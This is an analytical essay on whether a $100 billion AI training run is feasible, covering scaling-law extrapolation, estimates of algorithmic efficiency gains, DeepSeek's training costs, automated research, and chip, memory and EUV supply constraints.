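Reinforcement learning may already have used up its easiest gains. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that reinforcement learning compute had almost caught up with pretraining compute by the time of Grok 4. METR measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete, and the paper attributes the recent acceleration in this measure to that catch-up. If so, the acceleration would be a one-time shift that brings the longer trend forward by less than a year. The capability index kept rising through 2026, which counts somewhat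 against this explanation, though better pretraining could be responsible for the rise instead.

Lu also notes that researchers have not agreed on one formula for the returns to reinforcement learning or to compute at the time of use. A developer planning a $10 billion pretraining run can extrapolate a curve from its own smaller runs, but it has no comparably well-tested curve for $10 billion of reinforcement learning.

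### Ten and a hundred times today's scale

Ten times the compute of GPT-6 Astra is about 10²⁸ FLOP, and a hundred times is about 10²⁹. No known run has come close to either. Chinchilla confirmed a prediction, made from runs about 190 times smaller, of how best to divide compute between model size and training data. Extrapolating that far has therefore worked before for this one question, but at a much smaller scale and with plenty of fresh text.

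In 2030, $100 billion of chip rental should buy about 3×10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 300 times the compute of Astra. If the corrected formula still held, and both runs were all pretraining, the larger run's loss would be only about 0.027 lower. The standard error on the floor E is 0.03, so nobody can tell from this fit how much further the loss can fall. There is also no accepted theory of why loss follows a power law, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes the reason as still unclear.

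Data are the most obvious obstacle. Hoffmann and colleagues project that the best use of 1.3×10²⁸ FLOP is to train a 10-trillion-parameter model on 216 trillion tokens, about 14 times as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. A run of 3×10²⁹ FLOP would need about 1,000 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. The experiments behind these figures never trained a model on the same text twice, so they don't show what happens when the text runs out.

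Developers may be able to reuse training text. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) trained models repeatedly on a fixed set of text. With older recipes, the loss eventually rose as compute increased. It kept falling when they used much larger models, put stronger limits on parameter values, and combined the predictions of several models. Extrapolated to 10²⁹ FLOP and 5 trillion tokens, their formula gives about 7,000 times as many parameters as the Chinchilla rule. They checked that their training settings stayed close to the best ones at up to 16 times the compute of the runs they had fitted, but 10²⁹ FLOP is far beyond their experiments.

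Lower loss would not necessarily keep bringing useful abilities at that scale, but Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss on its code test reaches 0.68 to 0.70. If loss fell by 0.156 a year, it would go from 0.76 to that range in about five months. At the rate from before February 2026, it would take about three years.

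## Whether better algorithms lower the bill

Algorithms keep improving, so any given ability gets cheaper to train. If the compute required falls 3-fold a year, a common estimate, and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute as the year before, the cost falls about 4.5-fold a year. Renting chips to train a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would then cost about $1.5 billion in 2026, $75 million in 2028 and less than $4 million in 2030.

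The usual reply is that efficiency lowers the price of matching an earlier model, but the leading companies spend the savings on a better one. If training budgets also rise 3.5-fold a year, the rate on Epoch AI's dashboard, the effective compute of the largest run grows about 16-fold a year. A company that kept its budget flat would fall behind its rivals in effective compute by a factor of 3.5 every year. Spending has risen along with efficiency. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American spending on AI compute grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, and raw computing capacity by more than 200%.

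This record covers a period when better models kept attracting money, so it doesn't show that developers will pay sixty times as much for the next few steps. The objection is right for a fixed target, since the estimated cost of reaching 10³² effective FLOP in 2030 ranged from $2 trillion to $0.6 billion depending on software progress alone. The case for $100 billion runs therefore depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve and whether they would keep improving without larger runs.

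### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published the best-known estimate in 2024. They collected test results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which later models get more out of each parameter and each token. In simplified form,

L = E + A/(N × e^(gt))^α + B/(D × e^(ht))^β

where t is the number of years since the start, and g and h are the yearly rates at which better algorithms stretch parameters and data. The compute needed for a given loss falls at the rate g + h. They found that it halved about every eight months, which is 2.8-fold a year, usually rounded to 3. The 95% interval ran from five to fourteen months.

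The method credits better algorithms with any improvement that model size and data can't explain. Nobody retrained the old models at modern scale, and companies with more compute also tend to have better algorithms, so the two are hard to separate. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might cut the estimated total gain about tenfold.

Sevilla gave the podcaster Filan a more concrete example in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*. The programmer Andrej Karpathy guessed that GPT-2 had cost about $100,000 to train in 2019, and in 2024 he trained an equally good model for about $700. On those figures, the cost fell 2.7-fold a year, or 2-fold after removing the 35% yearly improvement in chips that Sevilla cites. But the starting figure is uncertain, and Epoch AI's amortised cost for GPT-2 is only about $4,000, which would eliminate most of the saving.

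Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems. Patel and Han combined each year's published training recipe with each year's public data and compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests. For runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency improved about 1.9-fold a year.

Estimates based on matching the scores of existing models are far higher. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* groups models by capability and tracks the least compute used to reach each level. The median fall is 16-fold a year, and the average on a logarithmic scale is close to 60-fold. The analysis omits closed models without good compute estimates, which can exaggerate the fall. For example, if OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level first and with less compute, the starting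 point for that level is too high. Matching a score is also easier than reaching it first, since a later developer can train on an earlier model's output.

### Looking for the 22,000-fold gain

Ho and colleagues' estimate adds up to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), mostly at MIT, tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. They began with ablation experiments, replacing one part of a small transformer at a time with an older version and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The parts included the optimiser, the method of encoding word order, and the normalisation that keeps numbers inside the network in a steady range.

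Most of the changes gave less than a twofold improvement. The separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, multiply to 21.7-fold, but combining the changes gave 7.9-fold, presumably because some of them fix the same weakness. For changes they had not tested, the researchers used published estimates: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of cutting text into tokens. This brings the total to about 76-fold, which is 290 times too small.

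They then tested whether the gains grow with scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. They also trained a "retro" transformer, with four of its parts replaced by early versions. As compute increased, the modern and retro transformers improved at almost the same rate, so the newer parts gave a roughly constant advantage. The LSTM improved more slowly, so it fell further behind in larger runs.

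Gundlach and colleagues identified a second gain that depends on scale, which comes from replacing the 2020 advice on dividing compute between parameters and data with the advice Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave in 2022. They calculated this gain from a formula instead of measuring it, and used DeepMind's original constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues had already corrected. It is also unclear how many developers followed the older advice.

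Extrapolated to 1.3×10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, the gains are:

- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with a transformer
- 3.7-fold from dividing compute better
- 2.6-fold from everything that doesn't depend on scale

Together they give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the first two account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. Patel and Han's findings suggest that better data could account for much of that factor.

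The extrapolation is very long, since by the six-FLOP rule the largest transformer run took about 2×10¹⁷ FLOP, some 65,000 times less than the 2023 figure. Changing the gap between the two designs' exponents by 25% in either direction puts the total anywhere between 485-fold and 35,860-fold, even with the curves pinned to the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs. The two changes that depend on scale accounted for most of the gain under every assumption the group tried, so that finding is considerably more reliable than the total.

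### An advantage that grows with compute

The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted show how one invention can keep producing "progress" for years. With C as training compute, the loss above the floor is

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

retro transformer: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

Setting the two losses equal gives the number of times more compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with C FLOP:

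advantage ≈ 7.7×10⁻⁵ × C^0.328

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4×10¹⁷ | 14-fold |
| 10¹⁸ | 6.2×10¹⁹ | 62-fold |
| 10²⁰ | 2.8×10²² | 280-fold |
| 10²² | 1.3×10²⁵ | 1,300-fold |
| 10²⁴ | 5.8×10²⁷ | 5,800-fold |

At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilisation, chip rental costs about $1.6 million for the transformer in the last row and about $9 billion for the equivalent LSTM. The lower rows are far outside the range of the experiments, so they are more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for estimating the size of its effect.

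Every hundredfold increase in compute makes the advantage over the LSTM about 4.5 times as large, even without any new invention. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models, efficiency relative to the LSTM grows 59% a year from this one change. Gundlach and colleagues get a similar figure, 63%, for modern mixture-of-experts transformers. But when they compare the same models with ordinary transformers, the advantage stays at 2-fold, so the growth rate is zero. The measured speed of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which old algorithm researchers choose as the baseline.

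This makes software progress depend on hardware. If the largest runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the transformer would have given them a single 62-fold cut in compute needs. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the software term in Davidson's identity comes from cheaper chips and higher spending, and would stop growing once chips stopped getting cheaper and spending stopped rising. It also means that small developers gain less from the same published idea, and a company with $100 billion to spend gains the most.

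More recent inventions may follow the same pattern. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models. One found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, and in both the gain rose with compute, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2-fold gain. Reinforcement learning probably needs scale too, because a model has to succeed occasionally before there is anything to reinforce, but nobody has measured how its benefit changes with compute. A few improvements may help less as compute grows. Filtering training data helps small runs, but one study found that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

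All of this concerns pretraining, but some of the largest recent gains came later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that switching to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times the pretraining compute, though at a much higher cost per answer.

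### The price of use falls faster than the cost of training

The fastest widely quoted rate measures the fall in the price of using AI models, not training them. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That price fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, cost about $0.30 a question with a new OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

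The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall would come from shrinking profit margins rather than better algorithms.

The price a customer pays to run a finished model can fall even when training gets more expensive, because developers often spend extra compute on training a smaller model for longer. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 35 billion parameters reaches the same loss as the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla if it trains on 2.6 times as many tokens. Training then takes 30% more compute, but each token the model produces takes half as much. Better inference hardware also helps. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding that capacity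 for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while conventionally measured computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

Even as a measure of the price of using a model, the 13-fold figure describes the best deal available, not the typical price. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and found that, adjusted for model quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 2.1-fold. That rate is far from exact, since leaving out benchmarks that may have leaked into training data shifts it by 0.49 log points. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens, which cancelled out the lower price per token.

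| What falls | Fall per year | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for a fixed loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | Ho and colleagues |
| The same, reconstructed from experiments | 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Training compute for fixed test scores, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.9-fold | Patel and Han |
| Training compute to match an existing model's scores | 16-fold (median) | *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* |
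| Cheapest price of use for a fixed score | 13-fold | Roodman and Bye |
| Posted price of use, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold | Zhu |

Only the first three rows are relevant to the cost of a pretraining run. Cheaper use may even strengthen the case for large runs. In a February 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Sam Altman wrote that the price of a given level of AI falls about 10-fold a year and that "lower prices lead to much more use". With more use, a developer can spread the cost of training over more customers.

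### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million bought

The Chinese company DeepSeek made famous the objection that better algorithms lower the cost of training. In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek estimated that training DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million H800 chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

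The figure is plausible for what it covers. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. To finish in the 2.66 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for pretraining, the chips had to average 35% of their peak 16-bit speed, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which the chips process faster.

The $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's V3 counts only the rental value of the final run. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and experiments, and it also omits staff and the purchase of the cluster. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. At Aschenbrenner's rough estimate of $50,000 per chip, including the building and network, a cluster of that size costs about $100 million. If final runs took the same 10% to 23% of R&D compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, all the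 R&D compute behind V3 cost roughly $25 million to $60 million. The $5.6 million for one run is therefore not comparable to the tens of billions that American companies spend each year, which cover their whole budgets.

V3 was also less of a break with the trend than it seemed. Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4-fold a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists that figure alongside two estimates of about 3-fold. At those rates, if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, a model of the same quality should have cost $7.5 million to $10 million a year later, and DeepSeek did somewhat better than that.

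Followers can copy much of what leaders had to discover. When OpenAI showed with o1 that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason, it saved other labs from trying methods that fail. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. It put the cost of the additional training at $294,000, which again excludes the cost of V3, the model it built R1 on.

Followers can also train on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. The student model gets worked solutions that it might almost never have found by trial and error. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data contained text from those models, but says it did not add any on purpose. Nobody outside the two companies can tell how much this helped DeepSeek. DeepSeek also made real advances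 of its own, including a design that greatly reduces the memory a model needs while answering, and published them for rivals to use.

A follower can cheaply copy a level of capability that someone else has already paid to reach, but reaching a new level may still be expensive. Cheap copying also makes that expense harder to justify. If a rival can match a $100 billion model a year later for a small fraction of the cost, the leader has about a year to earn its money back.

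### Could research speed up without more chips?

Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research and improve its own algorithms so quickly that hardware hardly matters. If that happened, developers could reach very advanced AI without paying for a $100 billion run. Others argue that researchers learn from experiments, which need chips, so a million automated researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

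Scale-dependent gains seem to favour the second view. Using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought calculates that efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with compute growing as it did, but only 155-fold for runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. That lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13, and the transformer accounts for nearly all of the smaller gain. Halving Davidson's central estimate of 1.25 software doublings per doubling of research to match would put it well below the threshold for runaway growth. But his estimate comes from image recognition, so a correction based on language models may not fully apply.

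Forethought also gives an argument in the other direction. If each level of compute makes new algorithms worth finding, past progress is a poor guide to what researchers could find at 10³² FLOP, even if compute stopped growing there. A burst of software progress could then follow a large build-up of hardware, which would make hardware spending more important, at least until the burst began.

The most important factor here is how much compute a useful experiment takes. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, could supply roughly 1.9×10²⁸ FLOP in a year at 35% utilisation. Suppose half of that went to R&D and a tenth of the R&D share to final runs. The rest would be enough for about 8 million experiments the size of GPT-2, at around 10²¹ FLOP each, and many more researchers could do useful work. If a convincing test took a tenth of Astra's compute, the same amount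 would be enough for about 90, and even perfect researchers could do little beyond choosing those experiments more wisely.

Past advances suggest that many ideas can be tested with little compute. In 2025, Peter Barnett catalogued 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and concluded that about half would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2's training run, or with eight H100s. Gundlach and colleagues measured the transformer's growing advantage in three days on eight chips of a type Nvidia introduced in 2017. Researchers can therefore detect an invention that helps mainly at large scale by testing it at several small sizes and comparing how fast it and the older method improve. Gundlach's team, however, already knew which design to test and how to tune it. They also warn that some methods may look worse than the old ones until a run is large enough, and no number of small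 experiments would find those without a theory of what to expect.

People at the leading companies expect a good deal from research. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to the next burst of training advances. Lorica also reports Anthropic's warning that companies under a limit on pretraining could use the time to find better methods. But under such a limit, companies would still have all their chips for experiments. Neither prediction covers what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

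More researchers could probably speed up software progress on fixed hardware for a while, by choosing experiments better and using the many that need little compute. Sustained progress at several times today's pace would require the benefits of most remaining ideas to be visible in small tests, but the largest gains so far have grown with the size of the training run. A developer that expects this pattern to continue has a reason to keep buying chips even as its algorithms improve.

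## The chips a $100 billion run would need

The chips for a much larger training run have to come from an industry that takes years to expand. With $100 billion, a developer could buy a cluster of about 2 million H100-equivalents, or rent 10 to 13 million for a six-month run, which is between a fifth and a quarter of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2026. Existing factories can easily supply 2 million, but they could supply 10 to 13 million only by turning away most other customers for months.

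### How a chip gets made

Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that Nvidia's designs provide about two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, Amazon has its own Trainium chips, and AMD sells chips that compete with Nvidia's. Broadcom has also begun shipping OpenAI's first chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Broadcom's quarterly revenue from AI chips more than tripled in a year to $16.7 billion, and Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* describes demand as still rising.

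Chip designers had plenty to build in 2026, but some had ordered too late. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says in the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that Nvidia committed early to large orders it could not cancel. He says Google asked for more in late 2025, when demand for its Gemini models jumped, and learned that it could get perhaps 5% to 10% extra for 2026. Patel pieced this account together from supply-chain data.

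TSMC, the Taiwanese company that turned Google down, makes nearly all leading AI chips. It starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across, and adds and removes thin layers of material in thousands of steps. Lithography machines set the pattern of each layer by shining light through a stencil onto a light-sensitive coating. A wafer made with TSMC's 3-nanometre process goes through about 70 of these exposures. About 20 of them require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can draw the finest lines.

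Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. Inside each one, a laser hits falling droplets of tin three times so that they emit extreme ultraviolet light, and a set of nearly perfect mirrors focuses it. Successive layers of a chip have to line up to within about 3 nanometres. Patel estimates that ASML makes about 70 machines a year, which cost $300 million to $400 million each, and expects it to make 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030. The firms that make the mirrors and light sources depend on small numbers of highly specialised staff, and they planned for modest growth.

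In 2026 chipmakers had a greater shortage of finished buildings than of machines to put in them. A chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build. TSMC's capital spending fell slightly in both 2023 and 2024, just as AI companies began buying chips in bulk, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. It rose to $41 billion in 2025, and TSMC now plans $60 billion to $64 billion for 2026, according to 张's Chinese-language account of its October earnings call, *台积电法说会*. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January that the 2026 spending would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027. An additional 3-nanometre fab in Tainan should start production in the first half of 2028.

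The processor also needs very fast memory beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, by stacking memory chips on top of one another. A single stack of the newest kind transfers about 2.5 terabytes a second through 11 to 13 millimetres of the processor's edge. Ordinary memory would transfer only 64 to 128 gigabytes a second through the same space, so the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. But a wafer of HBM holds only a quarter to a third as many bits as a wafer of ordinary memory.

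The memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. By Patel's account, prices took about a year to reflect demand from AI, and the companies took another three to six months to start construction. He expects no significant new fabs until late 2027 or 2028.

TSMC then joins the processor and the memory using CoWoS, a method of advanced packaging. If this step fails, both the processor and its memory are wasted. Packaging plants are simpler than fabs, and TSMC expanded them quickly. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip component data gives a packaging capacity of 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, and a forecast of 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026.

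Finally, manufacturers mount the packaged chips in servers and connect them. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, but only about one terabyte a second between chips in the same rack and a tenth of that between racks. Installation has become faster. In May 2025, CoreWeave, a cloud company, was taking about three months to bring new hardware into service, but by the end of that year it was taking only weeks. Wei said in January that supplies of racks and cooling equipment looked adequate.

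### Memory, logic or power

People in the industry disagree about which of these inputs is scarcest, partly because the answer keeps changing. Epoch AI estimated that the four largest American designers of AI chips used 99% of the world's packaging capacity in the first quarter of 2025, but 84% by the fourth, as TSMC expanded. It estimated that their share of HBM rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% at the end of 2025. In 2025 they used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic wafers, the ones that become processors, and Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four combined.

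Memory was therefore probably the tightest limit in late 2025. The 97% is uncertain because it depends on how much HBM Nvidia had in its year-end inventory, but the full-year figure is still about 90%. In December 2025, a Micron executive called the gap between supply and demand the largest in their 25 years in the industry.

A month later, Wei gave a different answer. He had asked the cloud companies about electricity, and they told him that they had planned their power supply five or six years earlier and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". These customers had good reason to press him for more chips. But Wei was explaining why TSMC would spend a sum that made him nervous, and overbuilding would hurt TSMC more than anyone.

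Logic can be short in 2026 even though AI used only a tenth of it in 2025, because AI chips are moving to a newer generation of wafers. Most AI chips in 2025 came from TSMC's older 5-nanometre generation. Nvidia's new Rubin chips, Google's latest TPUs and Amazon's next Trainium all use 3-nanometre wafers, and so do many of the ordinary processors and network chips that go with them. Patel estimates that one gigawatt of Rubin hardware takes about 55,000 of these wafers. He also expects the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026. If all of that were Rubin, it would take 1.1 million wafers, compared with the roughly 1.3 million that TSMC shipped in all of 2025.

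TSMC has since increased its output a good deal. In the third quarter of 2026, 3-nanometre chips brought in 33% of its wafer revenue, according to 郑 (2026), *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. Total revenue was $46.7 billion, so at Epoch AI's price of $20,000 a wafer, TSMC shipped at most 770,000 3-nanometre wafers, compared with about 330,000 a year earlier. Higher prices may account for part of the increase. Even so, Wei said in October that the shortage was still large, that customers kept raising their orders, and that he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

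Nobody has published component figures for 2026 as detailed as Epoch AI's for 2025, so it is unclear whether memory or 3-nanometre logic is now scarcer. Both are in short supply, while packaging is much less of a problem than it was. A lack of electricity can delay particular sites, but Patel and Wei both consider chips the tighter limit on total computing capacity.

Patel expects the limit to become the supply of ASML's EUV machines around 2028 or 2029, once the new fabs are ready for them. A gigawatt of Rubin hardware, including the memory, takes about 2 million EUV exposures. Each machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or about 590,000 exposures a year, so producing a gigawatt of hardware a year takes about three and a half machines. Chipmakers own 250 to 300 EUV machines today and should have about 700 by the end of the decade. If all 700 worked on AI chips,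 they could supply 200 gigawatts a year.

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why chipmakers couldn't use older fabs that don't need EUV. A 2020-era A100 is only about three times slower than a Blackwell chip at 16-bit arithmetic. Dylan Patel replied that raw speed leaves out most of the difference. When running large Chinese models at 100 tokens a second, Blackwell does about 20 times as much work as the H100 generation. But TSMC makes both on the same generation of process, so the gain comes from better design and networking, some of which Nvidia could also build into a new chip for an old fab. The comparison is also for inference, where chips wait for data more than in pretraining. Older fabs would probably be a poor substitute, though perhaps not as poor as the factor of 20 suggests. Dylan Patel accepts that demand could become strong enough for chipmakers to use them anyway.

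### Turning $100 billion into chips

A site with 1.1 gigawatts of power and 700,000 H100-equivalents costs about $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent, the same as Aschenbrenner's estimate. At that price, a $100 billion cluster has 2 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom shipped that much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as about 800,000 TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

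If a developer spends the $100 billion on rent over six months, it can rent 10 to 13 million H100-equivalents. The interview with Patel puts the rent of a gigawatt at $10 billion to $13 billion a year, so spending at a rate of $200 billion a year rents 15 to 20 gigawatts. The chip count assumes that each gigawatt holds as many chips as the site above. The price of $2 an hour used for earlier estimates gives a similar figure of 11.4 million.

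Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that this total tripled during the year. That implies sales of about 13 million in 2025, including roughly 4 million in the last quarter. If quarterly sales have since grown 2.5-fold a year, they reached about 8 million in the third quarter of 2026, and companies will have bought about 50 million in total by the end of the year. Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips can be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, so these figures are approximate.

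The table also shows how much of each component the chips would need, based on average use per H100-equivalent in 2025.

| | $100 billion cluster | $100 billion of rent over six months |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 2 million | 10–13 million |
| World sales at the pace of autumn 2026 | three weeks | four to five months |
| Share of all chips sold by the end of 2026 | 4% | 20–26% |
| Advanced logic wafers | 55,000 | 270,000–360,000 |
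| Packaging wafers | 85,000 | 420,000–550,000 |
| HBM at 2025 prices | $5 billion | $24–31 billion |
| Training compute in six months at 35% utilisation | 1.1×10²⁸ FLOP | 5.5–7×10²⁸ FLOP |

In six months, the cluster would provide about 12 times the compute of GPT-6 Astra, and the rented chips would provide 60 to 75 times. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be the hardest part of the rented chips to supply. The world bought $35 billion of it in 2025, and the rented chips would contain two thirds to nine tenths of that amount.

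A buyer today would get more computing power per dollar and per gigawatt than the table suggests. Astra's Blackwell cluster would have cost about $6.5 billion for 250,000 H100-equivalents, or $26,000 each. At that price, $100 billion would buy nearly 4 million. Blackwell hardware also provides more than twice as much computing power per gigawatt, so 15 to 20 gigawatts could run over 20 million H100-equivalents. The component needs would rise in proportion.

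We can check this against Patel's figures for Rubin. He puts the full cost of a gigawatt at about $50 billion, so a $100 billion cluster has about two gigawatts. It needs about 110,000 3-nanometre wafers, 12,000 5-nanometre wafers and 340,000 memory wafers. The rented 15 to 20 gigawatts would take 2.6 to 3.4 million memory wafers and 850,000 to 1.1 million 3-nanometre wafers, which is at least two thirds of all the 3-nanometre wafers TSMC shipped in 2025.

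Very little of the $100 billion pays for the scarce components. Epoch AI puts the total cost of the logic, memory, packaging and other parts in 2025's AI chips at $52 billion, or about $3,900 per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the parts for 2 million H100-equivalents cost less than $8 billion. Most of the rest goes to the chip designers' profits, the servers and network, and the building. The EUV machines used to produce a gigawatt of Rubin chips cost about $1.2 billion and last for many years. Buyers could therefore pay much more for memory or wafers without greatly raising the cost of a cluster, but a new fab would still take at least two years to build.

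### Shulman's forecast about factories

In his 2023 interview, Carl Shulman said that existing factories could supply a $100 billion run and that a trillion-dollar run would require new ones. Nvidia was taking in about $25 billion a year and TSMC more than $50 billion. In 2021 Nvidia had accounted for only about 7.5% of TSMC's revenue, and much of that was for gaming. Shulman concluded that TSMC could make more than ten times as many AI chips by making fewer other chips. He thought this was enough for a $10 billion run, and that better chips such as the H100 would make a $100 billion run possible.

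He was right about logic chips. AI chips took about 7% of TSMC's advanced wafers in 2024 and 10% in 2025, so the company had plenty of capacity to redirect. But he did not mention packaging or HBM. TSMC could not convert phone-chip lines into packaging plants, and had to expand packaging almost fivefold in two years. Memory makers could shift some production to HBM, but each bit of HBM displaced three or four bits of ordinary memory.

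The forecast still holds if $100 billion is the price of the hardware, which is probably what Shulman meant. The industry now sells that much computing power every few weeks. A trillion-dollar cluster of Rubin chips would need 20 gigawatts, as much as Patel expects the United States to add in all of 2026. Today's fabs could produce the chips in about a year if they served almost nobody else, so in practice such a cluster would need new fabs, as Shulman said. If Shulman's $100 billion was rent, his forecast was too optimistic, because the upper estimate for a six-month run at that rental cost is also 20 gigawatts.

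Much of the slack Shulman relied on has since gone. Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost as high as in the entire year he cited. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips and server processors, made up 68% of that quarter's revenue, and smartphones made up 21%. If TSMC moved all its smartphone capacity to high-performance computing, output there would rise by less than a third.

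Patel's own forecasts suggest that more memory could shift from phones and PCs to AI, although he says it is "sort of impossible" to shift any more capacity from them. Consumer devices still use more than half of all memory. He estimates that the cost of the memory in an iPhone has risen from about $50 to about $150, and expects world smartphone sales to fall from 1.1 billion a year to about 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027. That would free a lot of memory for AI, though less than the fall in sales suggests, because the lost sales are mostly of cheap phones with little memory.

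Shulman also expected high prices to lead to extraordinary efforts to build fabs faster. Prices have risen, and companies have begun to respond. TSMC plans 13 new plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years, and analysts expect it to spend $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027. Tesla and SpaceX have started a chip factory project called Terafab, and TSMC is discussing whether to use some of the plant's capacity, on condition that TSMC runs it. Stratechery argues that TSMC will remain cautious until it has a serious competitor, because it would bear the losses from empty fabs, while its customers bear those from a shortage. All of this new capacity will come too late for a run that starts in 2027.

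### How much more a dollar will buy

Each generation of chips costs more but does far more arithmetic. The price of Nvidia's flagship chip rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022, but the newer chip performed 17 times as much computation per dollar. Over the longer term, performance per dollar has grown 1.32-fold a year, doubling about every two and a half years. Growth since 2023 has been faster, at 1.49-fold a year, but Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

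The faster rate may be hard to sustain. Some of the past gains came from using less precise numbers, since halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. AI developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so there is little left to cut. At the slower rate of 1.32-fold a year, a dollar in 2030 would buy only three times as much computation as in 2026, instead of nearly five times.

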